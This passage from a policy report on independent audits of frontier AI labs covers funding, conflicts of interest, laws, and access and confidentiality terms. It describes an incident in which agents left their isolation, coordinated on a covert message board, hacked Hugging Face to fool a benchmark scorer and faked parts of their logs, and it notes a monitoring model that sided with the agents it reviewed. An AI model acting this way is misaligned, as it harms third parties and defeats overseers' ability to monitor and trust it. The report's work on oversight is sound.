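| Accenture | Anthropic, for its work there | Direct funding | A commercial alliance built around Claude |

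None of these funding models looks like a permanent answer. Donations leave the assessor most independent, but the sums are small. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) sought about $5 million for each main line of work in 2026, about a fortieth of what Anthropic alone expects to spend each year on capacity with Accenture. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropy unpredictable and proposes that developers pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would help to start. A developer could then no longer punish an assessor by withholding its fee, but it could still choose a more lenient one next time unless someone else chose.

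The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit assessors as well as fund them, because developers currently select their own. Brundage proposes a related body that would check auditors' work and could fine them or withdraw their accreditation. Taking the choice of assessor away from the developer is probably worth more than changing who pays.

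### Personal ties and the AEF-1 standard

People who assess AI developers have often worked for them, and may live with a current employee or want a job there in the future. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that one of the lead outside investigators of the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee had also just left the company for METR. Gyges quotes METR acknowledging that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it worked from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees.

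The field's main attempt at common rules is AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve organisations, issued it in December 2025. Transluce, the AI oversight nonprofit that founded and chairs the forum, describes it in *Governance* as a standard and checklist. Brundage, whose AVERI colleagues helped write AEF-1, calls it a great start but an early "bronze standard". He wants a "gold standard" that settles practical matters such as when auditors should get information about training and whether they should use company laptops.

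AEF-1 includes a check on evaluators' employment and requires disclosure if a competitor of the assessed company owns part of the evaluator. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the standard leaves glaring loopholes. According to the paper, the employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard is also lenient about family, friends and colleagues, does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling the evaluator, and lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Nor, the paper argues, can it stop the hope of future access from biasing a current evaluation.

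He illustrates this with an invented family. Andy founds an AI company with his sister Ann, and they ask their father to invest. Andy then gives Ann his shares, leaves, and starts an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, Ann offers him a job at four times his salary, with equity to replace what he gave up.

Some of these loopholes would be easy to close in a contract. The parties could exclude anyone who had worked for the developer in, say, the past two years, and forbid the assessor's team to discuss jobs with the developer until some months after publication. If a team member's relative works at the company, someone else can usually take over the sensitive part of the work. Donors' shareholdings are harder to address, since a charity may not know what its backers own. Even if everyone follows the rules, an assessor who hopes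 to be given access again has a reason to be agreeable, and no disclosure form can remove that incentive. A multi-year agreement that the developer could not cancel over an unwelcome report would help more than another disclosure.

More broadly, the critics object to who funds the field. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, describes many of the forum's members as part of an ecosystem that grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources and has long supported work on AI risk. Gyges traces one chain of connections. The main funders of Coefficient Giving are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Coefficient funded the organisation from which METR split off, and later supported a programme at the research institute RAND that gave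 METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that the money was meant for METR from the start but admits having no proof.

None of this shows that a donor or a spouse has changed a finding. In May 2026, METR said that Anthropic's report did not support its own conclusion, a criticism that a captured reviewer would be unlikely to make. Still, outsiders cannot see the criticisms that an assessor decided not to make. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and that former lab employees are well suited to judging models. A reasonable compromise would be to keep people with close ties off the team that writes the conclusions, but let them explain to that team how a developer's systems work.

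### Leaving without a public note

In its 2026 pilot, METR let companies withdraw without any public record that they had taken part. There is a good case for this offer, since no law required companies to join and they could not know what METR would find in an untried kind of assessment. If withdrawing had meant bad publicity, cautious lawyers might have advised companies not to join. METR would then have had fewer companies to study and less non-public information about each.

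A reader who sees four companies in the final report cannot tell whether four or six began. Suppose each company independently has a chance *q* of an unfavourable result, and every company that gets one leaves. If four began, the chance that all four remain is (1 − *q*)⁴. If six began, the chance that exactly four remain is 15*q*²(1 − *q*)⁴, because there are 15 ways to choose which two leave. The last column below assumes the reader initially thought four and six were equally likely.

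| Chance of an unfavourable result | Four began and all stayed | Six began and two left | Reader's new estimate that six began |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 66% | 10% | 13% |
| 1 in 3 | 20% | 33% | 63% |
| 1 in 2 | 6% | 23% | 79% |

A reader's guess about the missing companies depends on how common bad results are, which is what the reader wanted to learn from the assessment. If no companies withdrew, four good results out of four would be decent evidence that fewer than half of such companies have serious problems, because if half did, four good results would occur only 6 percent of the time. But when companies with bad results withdraw silently, every published result is favourable however bad the industry is.

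Real exits would be less clear-cut. A company might leave because it lacked staff time or disliked the security arrangements, and METR's pilot reached a mixed conclusion about the participants as a group instead of passing or failing each one. METR's published lists already leave some uncertainty about whether a company left. METR's *Why donate?* names Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as participants in the Frontier Risk Report, whereas its general list of partners in piloting risk assessments also includes Amazon. Amazon may have joined a separate exercise, but the two lists don't show whether it did.

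A company that can leave quietly also has leverage over the assessor while it stays. METR, to its credit, has acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies shaped some of its judgements. Voluntary participation therefore affects the findings as well as which companies appear in the report. If an assessor softens a sentence to keep a company from leaving, readers see a full set of participants but a milder finding than the assessor would otherwise have published.

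An assessor could keep most of the benefit of letting companies withdraw unnamed, with fewer drawbacks. It could let them leave without being named until it shares its first findings with them, and name any that leave after that. An early departure would then reveal little about the results, because the company would not have seen them. If companies refused this arrangement, the assessor could publish only the numbers, such as "six began and four finished". With so few frontier developers, people would guess which ones had left, but they would at least know that some had.

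### What makes a developer take part

Anthropic says it invites assessors in because it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. A developer can also learn from the process. For example, METR's questions led Anthropic to correct its account of its own training.

Brundage expects commercial pressure to help persuade developers to accept audits. Businesses that build on a model may want assurance that it has no hidden risks, and insurers could require an audit before covering them or the developers. Investors have similar reasons to ask for one. Shareholders might sue a publicly traded developer if a safety failure sank its share price and it had never hired an auditor. These pressures are strongest for harms whose costs would fall on customers and investors. An insurer can price the risk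 that a model deletes a client's files, but it is much less clear how it would price a loss of control that could bankrupt the insurer too.

Political pressure produced the broadest promise so far, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which developers and President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement by six companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The signatories promised to bring in independent auditors to check whether the companies' systems behave as intended, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

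Checking whether a model behaves as intended is narrower than assessing whether the company is dangerous. An auditor could do the first without examining who can steal the model's weights. The published accounts of the Accord also give no schedule for the audits and no penalty for skipping them. The Accord may still have had some effect, because Anthropic cited it two weeks later when it announced METR's access. But Anthropic had promised to embed evaluators before it signed, so it would probably have given METR access anyway. Henry Papadatos, who runs the nonprofit SaferAI, told Curi that this kind of voluntary transparency depends on the companies' goodwill, which he does not think is enough.

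A developer can also withdraw voluntary cooperation most easily when an assessor has found something. Gyges makes this point about METR's place inside Anthropic, where the company can end the arrangement and METR cannot prevent it. A voluntary promise would be worth more if it named the assessor, ran for a fixed term, and committed the developer to announcing publicly if it ended the arrangement early.

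### What laws and bills require

No law in force in California, New York or the European Union requires a frontier developer to undergo regular outside assessment of the whole company. The closest equivalent is in the EU, but it covers models rather than the company as a whole.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. It does not require an outside evaluation, although the European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Developers can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice, which is voluntary. Its signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose "systemic risk", and to give outside evaluators free access. They may go without an outside evaluation if the model is about as safe as one already shown to be acceptable, or if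 they searched early and could not find anyone qualified. These duties apply to models headed for the European market, so a model like Anthropic's Model 2, which had no planned release, could easily go without an outside evaluation.

California's SB 53 relies on disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework that includes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, though they could lawfully report no involvement. An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed this requirement before the bill passed. Developers must also regularly send the state a summary of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December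 2025 after agreeing to changes that brought it close to California's law.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three congressional proposals as they stood on 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closest to lab-level assessment because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

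| Measure | Does it require outside assessment? | Of what, and how often | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Companies promise to work with independent auditors | Whether systems work as intended; no schedule reported | Signed in September 2026; voluntary |
| EU AI Act | No, but the Commission may carry out its own | Powerful general-purpose models; when the Commission decides | In force; Commission enforcement powers began in August 2026 |
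| EU Code of Practice | Yes, for signatories, with exceptions | Models posing systemic risk; as part of each model's risk assessment | In use; voluntary |
| California SB 53 | No, only disclosure of any that took place | Disclosure with each new model; framework reviewed yearly | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | No, only disclosure | Similar to California | Signed; takes effect in January 2027 |
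| FRONTIER Act | It would set up federal evaluations, without binding safety standards | Frontier AI; no interval reported | Bill |
| MONITOR Act | Yes, through government approval | Advanced models; before each release | Bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Yes, by government evaluators | Work inside the company; a continuing presence | Discussion draft; most measures would start after 18 months |

Government evaluators would solve several of the problems above, because the developer would not pay or choose them and could not quietly withdraw from the assessment. They could still face political pressure, since an administration might not welcome findings that embarrass its supporters or slow an industry it wants to promote. The Straits Times reported, for example, that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political action committee aligned with President Trump.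 A law requiring evaluators to publish their methods and disagreements would make such pressure easier to notice.

The value of a mandate also depends on the quality of the assessment it requires. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could neglect the harms that most affect people, or do more to protect AI companies than the public. A weak requirement might in one respect be worse than none, because a company that had passed a shallow compulsory audit could cite it in its defense after an accident.

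### The objection that mandates favour incumbents

Large developers have been among the loudest supporters of outside assessment, which makes some people suspicious. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that included outside testing and evaluators inside labs. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026).

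Assessment could also favor established companies economically, because much of its cost does not depend on the size of the company. An assessment costing $5 million a year would take a tenth of the revenue of a developer earning $50 million, but a thousandth of the revenue of one earning $5 billion. Established companies also know the assessors and help to shape the standards, which may come to match their existing practices. Bak-Coleman complains that AEF-1 does not expressly bar competitors from controlling evaluators, and a new company would have good reason to object if an evaluator under a rival's control could inspect it.

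The usual reply to concerns about burdening small companies is to exempt them. SB 53 puts its heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so most start-ups are exempt from them. Supporters of mandatory assessment can add that the voluntary system is also unfair, because a developer that accepts scrutiny spends staff time on it and risks embarrassment, while a competitor that refuses avoids both. Requiring assessment of all large developers would remove this disadvantage for the more careful ones.

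This answers most of the objection, but a small company could still train a dangerous model. A threshold based only on revenue would miss that company, and one based on capability could require a start-up to pay for an assessment it can't afford. A pooled fund that charged developers according to their revenue could cover the cost. The objection is stronger against schemes like the MONITOR Act, under which a developer must wait for approval before release, because a company with one product is less able to survive a delay than a company with several.

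### Whether there are enough assessors

Too few people are qualified to assess every frontier developer at the depth these proposals imply. Gyges puts METR's staff at about 35 and doubts that many of them work directly on evaluations. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees were working inside Anthropic in October. If METR sent six people to each of the four companies in its pilot, it would need 24, more than two-thirds of its staff.

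Assessors compete for staff mainly with the companies they assess. Kahn notes that few people have both the technical and governance skills needed, and that developers often hire them away with lucrative offers. Barnes described the same problem at METR, where recruitment depended partly on raising enough money to compete with rapidly rising pay. Independence rules shrink the pool further, because most of the people who best understand how frontier models are trained learned it at a frontier developer.

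Brundage proposes teams whose members each have part of the expertise, such as staff from an established audit firm, specialists in breaking into computer systems, researchers from an AI safety nonprofit and perhaps an academic. This should work well for questions such as who can access the model weights, which resemble work that security auditors already do. Anthropic is doing something similar across organisations by using SecureBio, METR and Accenture, and it has begun talks with Hugging Face. But experience in neighbouring fields does not transfer automatically. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that many existing evaluations measure only performance and omit matters such as how often a model creates software vulnerabilities.

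Hiring more auditors will not be enough to assess loss-of-control risk. Nobody can yet train hundreds of them because, as Cotra found, there are no settled methods to teach them. The EU has begun with the more tractable question of who should count as qualified. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of a workshop on evaluators' qualifications and independence. Who qualifies matters because a developer that cannot find a qualified evaluator may be able to use the Code's exception.

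Brundage worries that demand could grow too fast, leading auditors to turn out many poor audits to meet unrealistic deadlines and make a profit. Legislators could reduce this risk by starting with the few largest developers and with safeguards that auditors already know how to check. The 18 months before most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would begin might be enough to recruit and train teams for these checks, but it is a short time to develop a science of detecting hidden goals.

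## Agreeing access to models, records, staff and systems

A developer that agrees to an assessment must still decide what the assessor may see. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues noted in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that developers usually settle this in one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public. The terms of two arrangements from 2026 are partly public. OpenAI let outside investigators describe the scope and general terms of their work on a serious hacking incident, and Anthropic announced some of the terms on which METR's staff now work in its offices.

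### What an assessor can ask for

The table starts with what anyone can read and ends with a desk inside the company.

| Access | Question it helps answer | Cost in secrecy and security | Cost in staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public documents | What has the developer claimed and promised? | None | None beyond writing them |
| Unredacted risk report | Does the withheld evidence support the argument? | Some trade secrets leave the company | Little, until the assessor has questions |
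| Model access | What can the model do? | Small for a released model; news of an unreleased one could leak | Setting up accounts and computing power |
| Raw chains of thought | Why did the model act as it did, and was it holding back? | Competitors could use the text to improve their own models | Little |
| Versions without safeguards | What could someone do after getting past the protections? | Severe if a thief gets the same access | Supervising a special setup |
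| Training information | What caused a behaviour, and did training reward hiding it? | Exposes some of the company's most valuable secrets | High if staff have to run new experiments |
| Incident logs | What have the models already done wrong? | Embarrassment, legal exposure and users' private data | High, because someone has to search the records |
| Staff interviews | How do safeguards and decisions work in practice? | Employees may reveal more than they meant to | Hours of busy people's time |
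| A place inside the company | What has nobody thought to mention? | Continuing exposure to most of the above | Onboarding, then frequent small questions |

Forms of access further down the table do not always place a greater burden on the developer. An hour's interview may be much less of a burden than lending out a model that will help anyone hack.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows what an unredacted version can add. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public AI had sped up its research considerably but had not doubled its pace. The private version gave a central estimate just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said there that a true figure above two was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. A doubling in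 the pace of AI progress is one condition of Anthropic's early warning threshold, so someone with only the public version would have thought the company was further from that threshold than its own staff did.

An unredacted report is easy to share because it already exists, but the developer chose what went into it, so assessors usually ask for other material as well. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists evidence retained from an earlier review, including five passages missing from the public report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to METR's questions. The internal draft may be especially useful because it can show where the company's own staff were unconvinced.

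Access to a model lets an assessor run its own tests, but those tests may be too easy to show the limits of the model's abilities. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks through an API. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, and METR could not put an upper limit on its abilities from the tests alone. A little extra information from Anthropic supported METR's impression that the model was roughly in line with earlier progress. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. As models become too capable for the available tests, assessors will have to write harder ones or rely more on what the developer tells them.

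Testing the model alone may also not be enough. The software that turns a model into an agent is called a harness. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, argued in October that a better harness could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. An assessor studying internal deployment should therefore ask for the harness the company's own staff use.

In a July 2026 proposal, METR set out what it would need to find the cause of a serious incident. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR said investigators should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and use an AI model to search the training data for similar behaviour. For deeper work, METR also suggested ablations, which remove part of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. Ablations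 are expensive because they require training a model again, which the developer's engineers would probably have to do.

Incident logs give an assessor evidence from real use. According to The Decoder, METR's Frontier Risk Report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Logs contain only what the company noticed, but asking for them can prompt the company to search more thoroughly. Anthropic, for example, found its January 2026 break-in while gathering material for METR.

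### Investigating the Hugging Face hack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs cannot be broken into that way. OpenAI meant to keep its agents isolated from one another, but some agents with impossible tasks discovered they could leave messages in a shared repository of software packages. Roughly 1,200 agents joined this improvised message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked so that they could fool it.

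These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR's Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra carried out the work with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and began that evening. OpenAI had planned for two days on its premises but invited them back on 5–6 and 15–16 August, for six days in all.

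OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly all the data the investigators saw was from 7 July or later. OpenAI said it chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to the package repository that day, and 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place then. But OpenAI had also disclosed that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May and continued to compromise its own infrastructure after 13 July. The chosen dates therefore suit the question of how agents attacked Hugging Face much better than whether OpenAI could control its agents. For the second question, the excluded week in which agents took over more of OpenAI's systems may be the most important period.

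The investigators had seven questions to answer:

1. Which models were involved, and were they in internal use or only under test?
2. What instructions did they have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason about it?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. How did they collaborate?
7. Did the benchmark itself contribute to the misbehaviour?

The first six questions resembled ones in METR's July proposal, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The agreement left out whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also left out OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs. Someone would need to know these things to predict whether the incident could happen again. But METR had acknowledged in July that a full investigation could take weeks or months,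 and that a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner.

The investigators had much less access than METR had asked for in July, particularly to the main model and to training.

| METR's July proposal | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents, but not the research model that accounted for about 95% |
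| Complete transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, covering a little over 90% of agents' activity on the main message board |
| Staff interviews | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of training data | Outside the agreed questions |
| Ablations | Outside the agreed questions |

OpenAI called the main model HPIM, for "highly-persistent internal model". The company told the investigators that its own researchers could not use HPIM either, because it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident. This was a reasonable precaution with a model that had just helped hack another company, but it also meant that nobody outside OpenAI could test whether HPIM would attack again in a similar situation. Supervised tests on an isolated copy might have answered that, at some risk.

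The two extra visits considerably improved the evidence. At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. That search would tend to miss agents that used the message board but didn't take part in the attack. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for agents that had interacted with the main board. The investigators then randomly sampled 100 messages and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents that wrote well over 95 percent of the relevant messages.

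The larger set also let the investigators correct a serious misunderstanding. They had thought "PHASEONE", a word that appeared often on the board, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, and that it usually referred to an agent that had given others hundreds of assignments. If OpenAI had not invited them back, their published account could have missed one of the main organisers.

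The investigators still could not search OpenAI's systems directly and had to ask for each dataset. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed no sign of redaction. But some agents had learned to fake parts of their own records, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contained at least one faked action. The investigators found only small, obvious fakes but could not rule out subtler ones.

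The investigators could not read all this by hand, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the average was two million, 1,300 of them would contain roughly two billion words, which would take one person more than 60 years to read full-time. The investigators instead analysed them with OpenAI's models, using about $400,000 worth of free credits in six days. OpenAI raised their rate limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. It also had to give them a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its cybersecurity filters, which had interfered with the analysis. Assessors may need a model without such safeguards even when they only want it to read about hacking.

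Using Sol to read the transcripts was awkward because copies of it had taken part in the attack. METR found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. Sol's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive, and a second Sol agent suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. Sol also missed a lot of data while making a figure and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators did not catch Sol lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

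A model from another developer would probably have been less sympathetic, but to use one, OpenAI would have had to send its secrets to a competitor. An open-weight model running on OpenAI's own computers could have avoided that, though it might have been worse at interpreting the transcripts. Even having two unrelated models summarise a sample of the same transcripts would have given some idea of how much Sol's viewpoint had affected the findings.

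### Employee-like access at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes, the six METR employees have company equipment and workspace, and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. They are allowed to publish their findings, and *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) also reported that Anthropic has no veto.

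Anthropic wrote in September, when it announced its partnership with Accenture, that embedded evaluators can observe models during training, follow decisions about how staff build and deploy them, and speak directly to employees. Such access addresses a basic weakness of the OpenAI investigation, in which outsiders had to know that a dataset existed before they could request it. An evaluator who attends ordinary meetings might hear about a problem before anyone logs it.

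METR's access resembles that of the risk teams, so it may not see what those teams cannot see. Anthropic can also require redactions in predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides what belongs in them. The published terms give METR no power to stop a training run or a release. Anthropic has compared the arrangement to bank examiners who work inside the institutions they oversee, but those examiners have legal authority.

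"Employee-like" is also vague, since an engineer, a lawyer and a security team member at the same company can have very different access. Anthropic acknowledged in September that no standards yet exist for what information embedded evaluators should receive. It aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support these evaluators, including with access. A useful standard would list the systems evaluators can open by themselves, those they can see only with an employee present, and those that remain closed to them. The public could then tell whether "employee-like" access included, for example, training data or the records of a decision to deploy a model internally.

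METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic, published on 5 November, suggests what wider access can achieve. METR had the private risk report and extensive other non-public data when it concluded that the July models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold. But METR said Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which is broader than the redaction terms EconoTimes had reported in October. It is unclear whether the assessment began under older terms.

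Working inside Anthropic could also make evaluators less critical. People who share an office for months tend to make friends and adopt the assumptions of those around them. METR could reduce this risk by rotating its staff and having colleagues who work elsewhere review the evaluators' conclusions, though those colleagues would need access to at least some of the same secrets.

### Keeping a developer's secrets

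An assessor that works with several competing developers could do a lot of damage by accidentally leaking confidential information. METR described its precautions as they stood in February 2026. It sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to "internally siloed", and starts document and channel names with the level. For an unreleased model, only the researchers directly involved may know what it can do, when the evaluation will happen and which company made it. They refer to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", and to its developer as the "playful-panda lab". Only people working on the evaluation can generate or read the model's outputs, and they keep their analysis code in a separate copy that other staff cannot open.

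METR's list of easy mistakes includes putting a sensitive name in a calendar event that appears on a meeting-room display, and betting on public prediction markets on topics staff may have inside knowledge about. Saying that METR lacks access to a certain model is also risky, because a listener could work out by elimination which models it does have access to. New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock conversations, and METR keeps a log of slips.

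These rules protect developers but have some drawbacks for everyone else. METR's staff may comment on a developer using only public information, and METR tells them to avoid sweeping statements, such as that no lab can do a particular task, except in official communications. A METR researcher who knows that a public claim is wrong may therefore have to keep quiet about it. Restricting information to certain staff also leaves fewer colleagues able to spot a mistake in an evaluation.

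METR's technical protections include physical security keys or similarly strong logins, a list of permitted software, and automatic monitoring of activity logs. METR also has SOC 2 Type I certification, for which an outside auditor checks whether an organisation's security controls are suitably designed at one point in time, but not whether they keep working over the following months.

In March 2026, attackers stole an API key, a code that gives a program access to a model. They used it to run up about $600,000 in credits, and nobody noticed for weeks, according to *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* (Woollacott, 2026). In May, attackers systematically probed METR's publicly reachable systems and tried unsuccessfully to get internal data through a connection that METR had accidentally left exposed. METR (2026) believes that neither incident gave anyone sensitive information,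 but it treated both as near-misses and increased its spending on security.

The stolen key worked only for public models, so the thieves gained little they could not have bought. Weeks of criminal access to an unreleased model without safeguards would have been far more dangerous. The theft may have gone unnoticed partly because METR was not paying for the credits and so received no alarming bill. A spending limit on each key would have helped. Developers can also watch for unusual use, because every request goes through their own servers.

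Working on a developer's premises and computers avoids much of this risk, because the most sensitive material never has to leave the building. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some information only to part of an audit team, on site and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. For information too sensitive to share even then, they suggest that an AI system could analyse it and give auditors a summary. The experience with Sol is a reason for caution, because auditors who could not see the original material would have had little chance of noticing that a summary was too favourable. When assessors use the developer's computers, the developer may also be able to see which files they open and guess what they suspect.

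### Employees who talk to assessors

Documents usually need explaining, so an assessor depends on employees who are willing to speak frankly. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust". It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

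The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts who is right. Both could be partly true, because an employee whose job includes talking to an assessor can easily break a confidentiality rule if nobody has explained how the rule applies to those conversations. A developer needs such rules, because otherwise a disgruntled employee could pass trade secrets to an assessor and call it cooperation. But other employees may conclude that it is safer to say less. That would hamper an investigation like the one into the Hugging Face hack, which relied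 on nine researchers to explain the incident and how OpenAI had assembled the data.

An access agreement could prevent some of these disputes by stating in writing which employees may speak to the assessor, on which subjects and through which channels. It should let them speak without a manager present and protect them from punishment for anything they disclose within those limits. If the developer thinks someone has said too much, it can first ask the assessor to delete or restrict the information, and the assessor's confidentiality rules should allow for this. Embedded evaluators can also talk to employees informally, although in a shared office colleagues can see who talks to them.

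### Who decides how much access is enough

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are frontier developers, argues that outside assessments should be "fit-for-purpose", with developers choosing the timing and depth of each one to suit the model, how people will use it, the assessor's qualifications and the risk. The three purposes it describes are confirming the developer's own work, testing the developer's conclusions with different methods, and supplying expertise and staff that the developer lacks. The Forum thinks a limited check of the developer's work may be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold.

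Limiting access to what an audit needs is often sensible. An auditor checking whether filters run on contractors' chats needs to see the company's systems but not the model's weights. Repeating a developer's test requires a nearly identical model and the exact prompts and scoring rules, whereas a reviewer of the developer's reasoning may need only documents and someone to answer questions. Unnecessary access gives thieves another target. Brundage and colleagues also want access to be proportional to an audit's scope and the level of assurance it aims for.

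A developer may have to judge the risk before it can decide how closely an outsider should examine it. METR had extensive non-public evidence when it disagreed with Anthropic about the early warning threshold. A developer confident that it was well below such a threshold could have offered only a light check and never learned that a better-informed assessor would disagree.

The Frontier Model Forum's guidance also concentrates on models and explicitly excludes broader auditing practices. An assessor judging a whole company will often need to see how its safeguards work from day to day. The Forum acknowledges that documents describe intended designs and may reveal little about how those designs perform in practice.

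A better rule would be for the assessor to propose the access its question requires and for the developer to give a reason for anything it refuses. They could start with a small amount of data, as OpenAI and the Hugging Face investigators did, and add more whenever the assessor can explain which conclusion is weaker without it. The published findings should list the requests the developer refused. If an assessor asked to run the main model involved in an incident and was refused, readers would then know to give less weight to the assessor's conclusions about what that model might do next.

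## Setting the calendar: intervals, coverage dates and triggers

An assessor's evidence comes from a particular period. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack did not examine what OpenAI's agents did after 13 July, because OpenAI had set that as the end date. An assessor who plans to return regularly has to agree in advance on such dates and on what would bring the next assessment forward.

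### What starts an assessment

| Starting point | What it catches | What it misses | How a developer could time its work around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed interval | Slow changes, and models the company never releases | Anything that begins and ends between rounds, unless the assessor asks for records of the whole period | Begin using a risky model just after the coverage date |
| Public release | Dangers from the public's use of a new model | Unreleased models, and safeguards that fail between launches | Give the model to a few partners first and call it a test |
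| Capability threshold | A model that needs stronger safeguards than earlier ones | Abilities that the tests do not measure | Put off the tests, or the decision about what they show |
| Incident | Failures that really happened | Failures nobody noticed | Search slowly, or classify the event as minor |
| Continuous presence | Changes and decisions as they happen | Work in systems and meetings closed to the evaluators | Move sensitive work elsewhere, or end the arrangement |

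Anthropic's policy for its own risk reports combines a regular interval with triggers. The company publishes a report every three to six months. Between reports, it must analyse any model it releases that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It must do the same within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks. Without the 30-day rule, a model that staff began using the day after a coverage date could go about seven months before its first public analysis.

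However, the 30 days run from the company's own determination, so a company can delay the deadline by delaying that determination. An assessor could instead tie the trigger to something the company records anyway, such as the first day on which more than 50 employees used a model. Anthropic's 2024 policy had a trigger of this kind, which called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training that counts better algorithms as well as more computing power.

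A model's release date can be open to dispute. In April 2026 Anthropic gave 40 additional organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which other partners had been using for several weeks. gentic.news reported an argument that if the April expansion counted as public deployment, so did the earlier access, and Anthropic should have published a risk discussion when that access began. The argument depends on a disputed reading of Anthropic's policy. A contract could avoid the dispute by measuring deadlines from the date anyone outside the company first uses the model.

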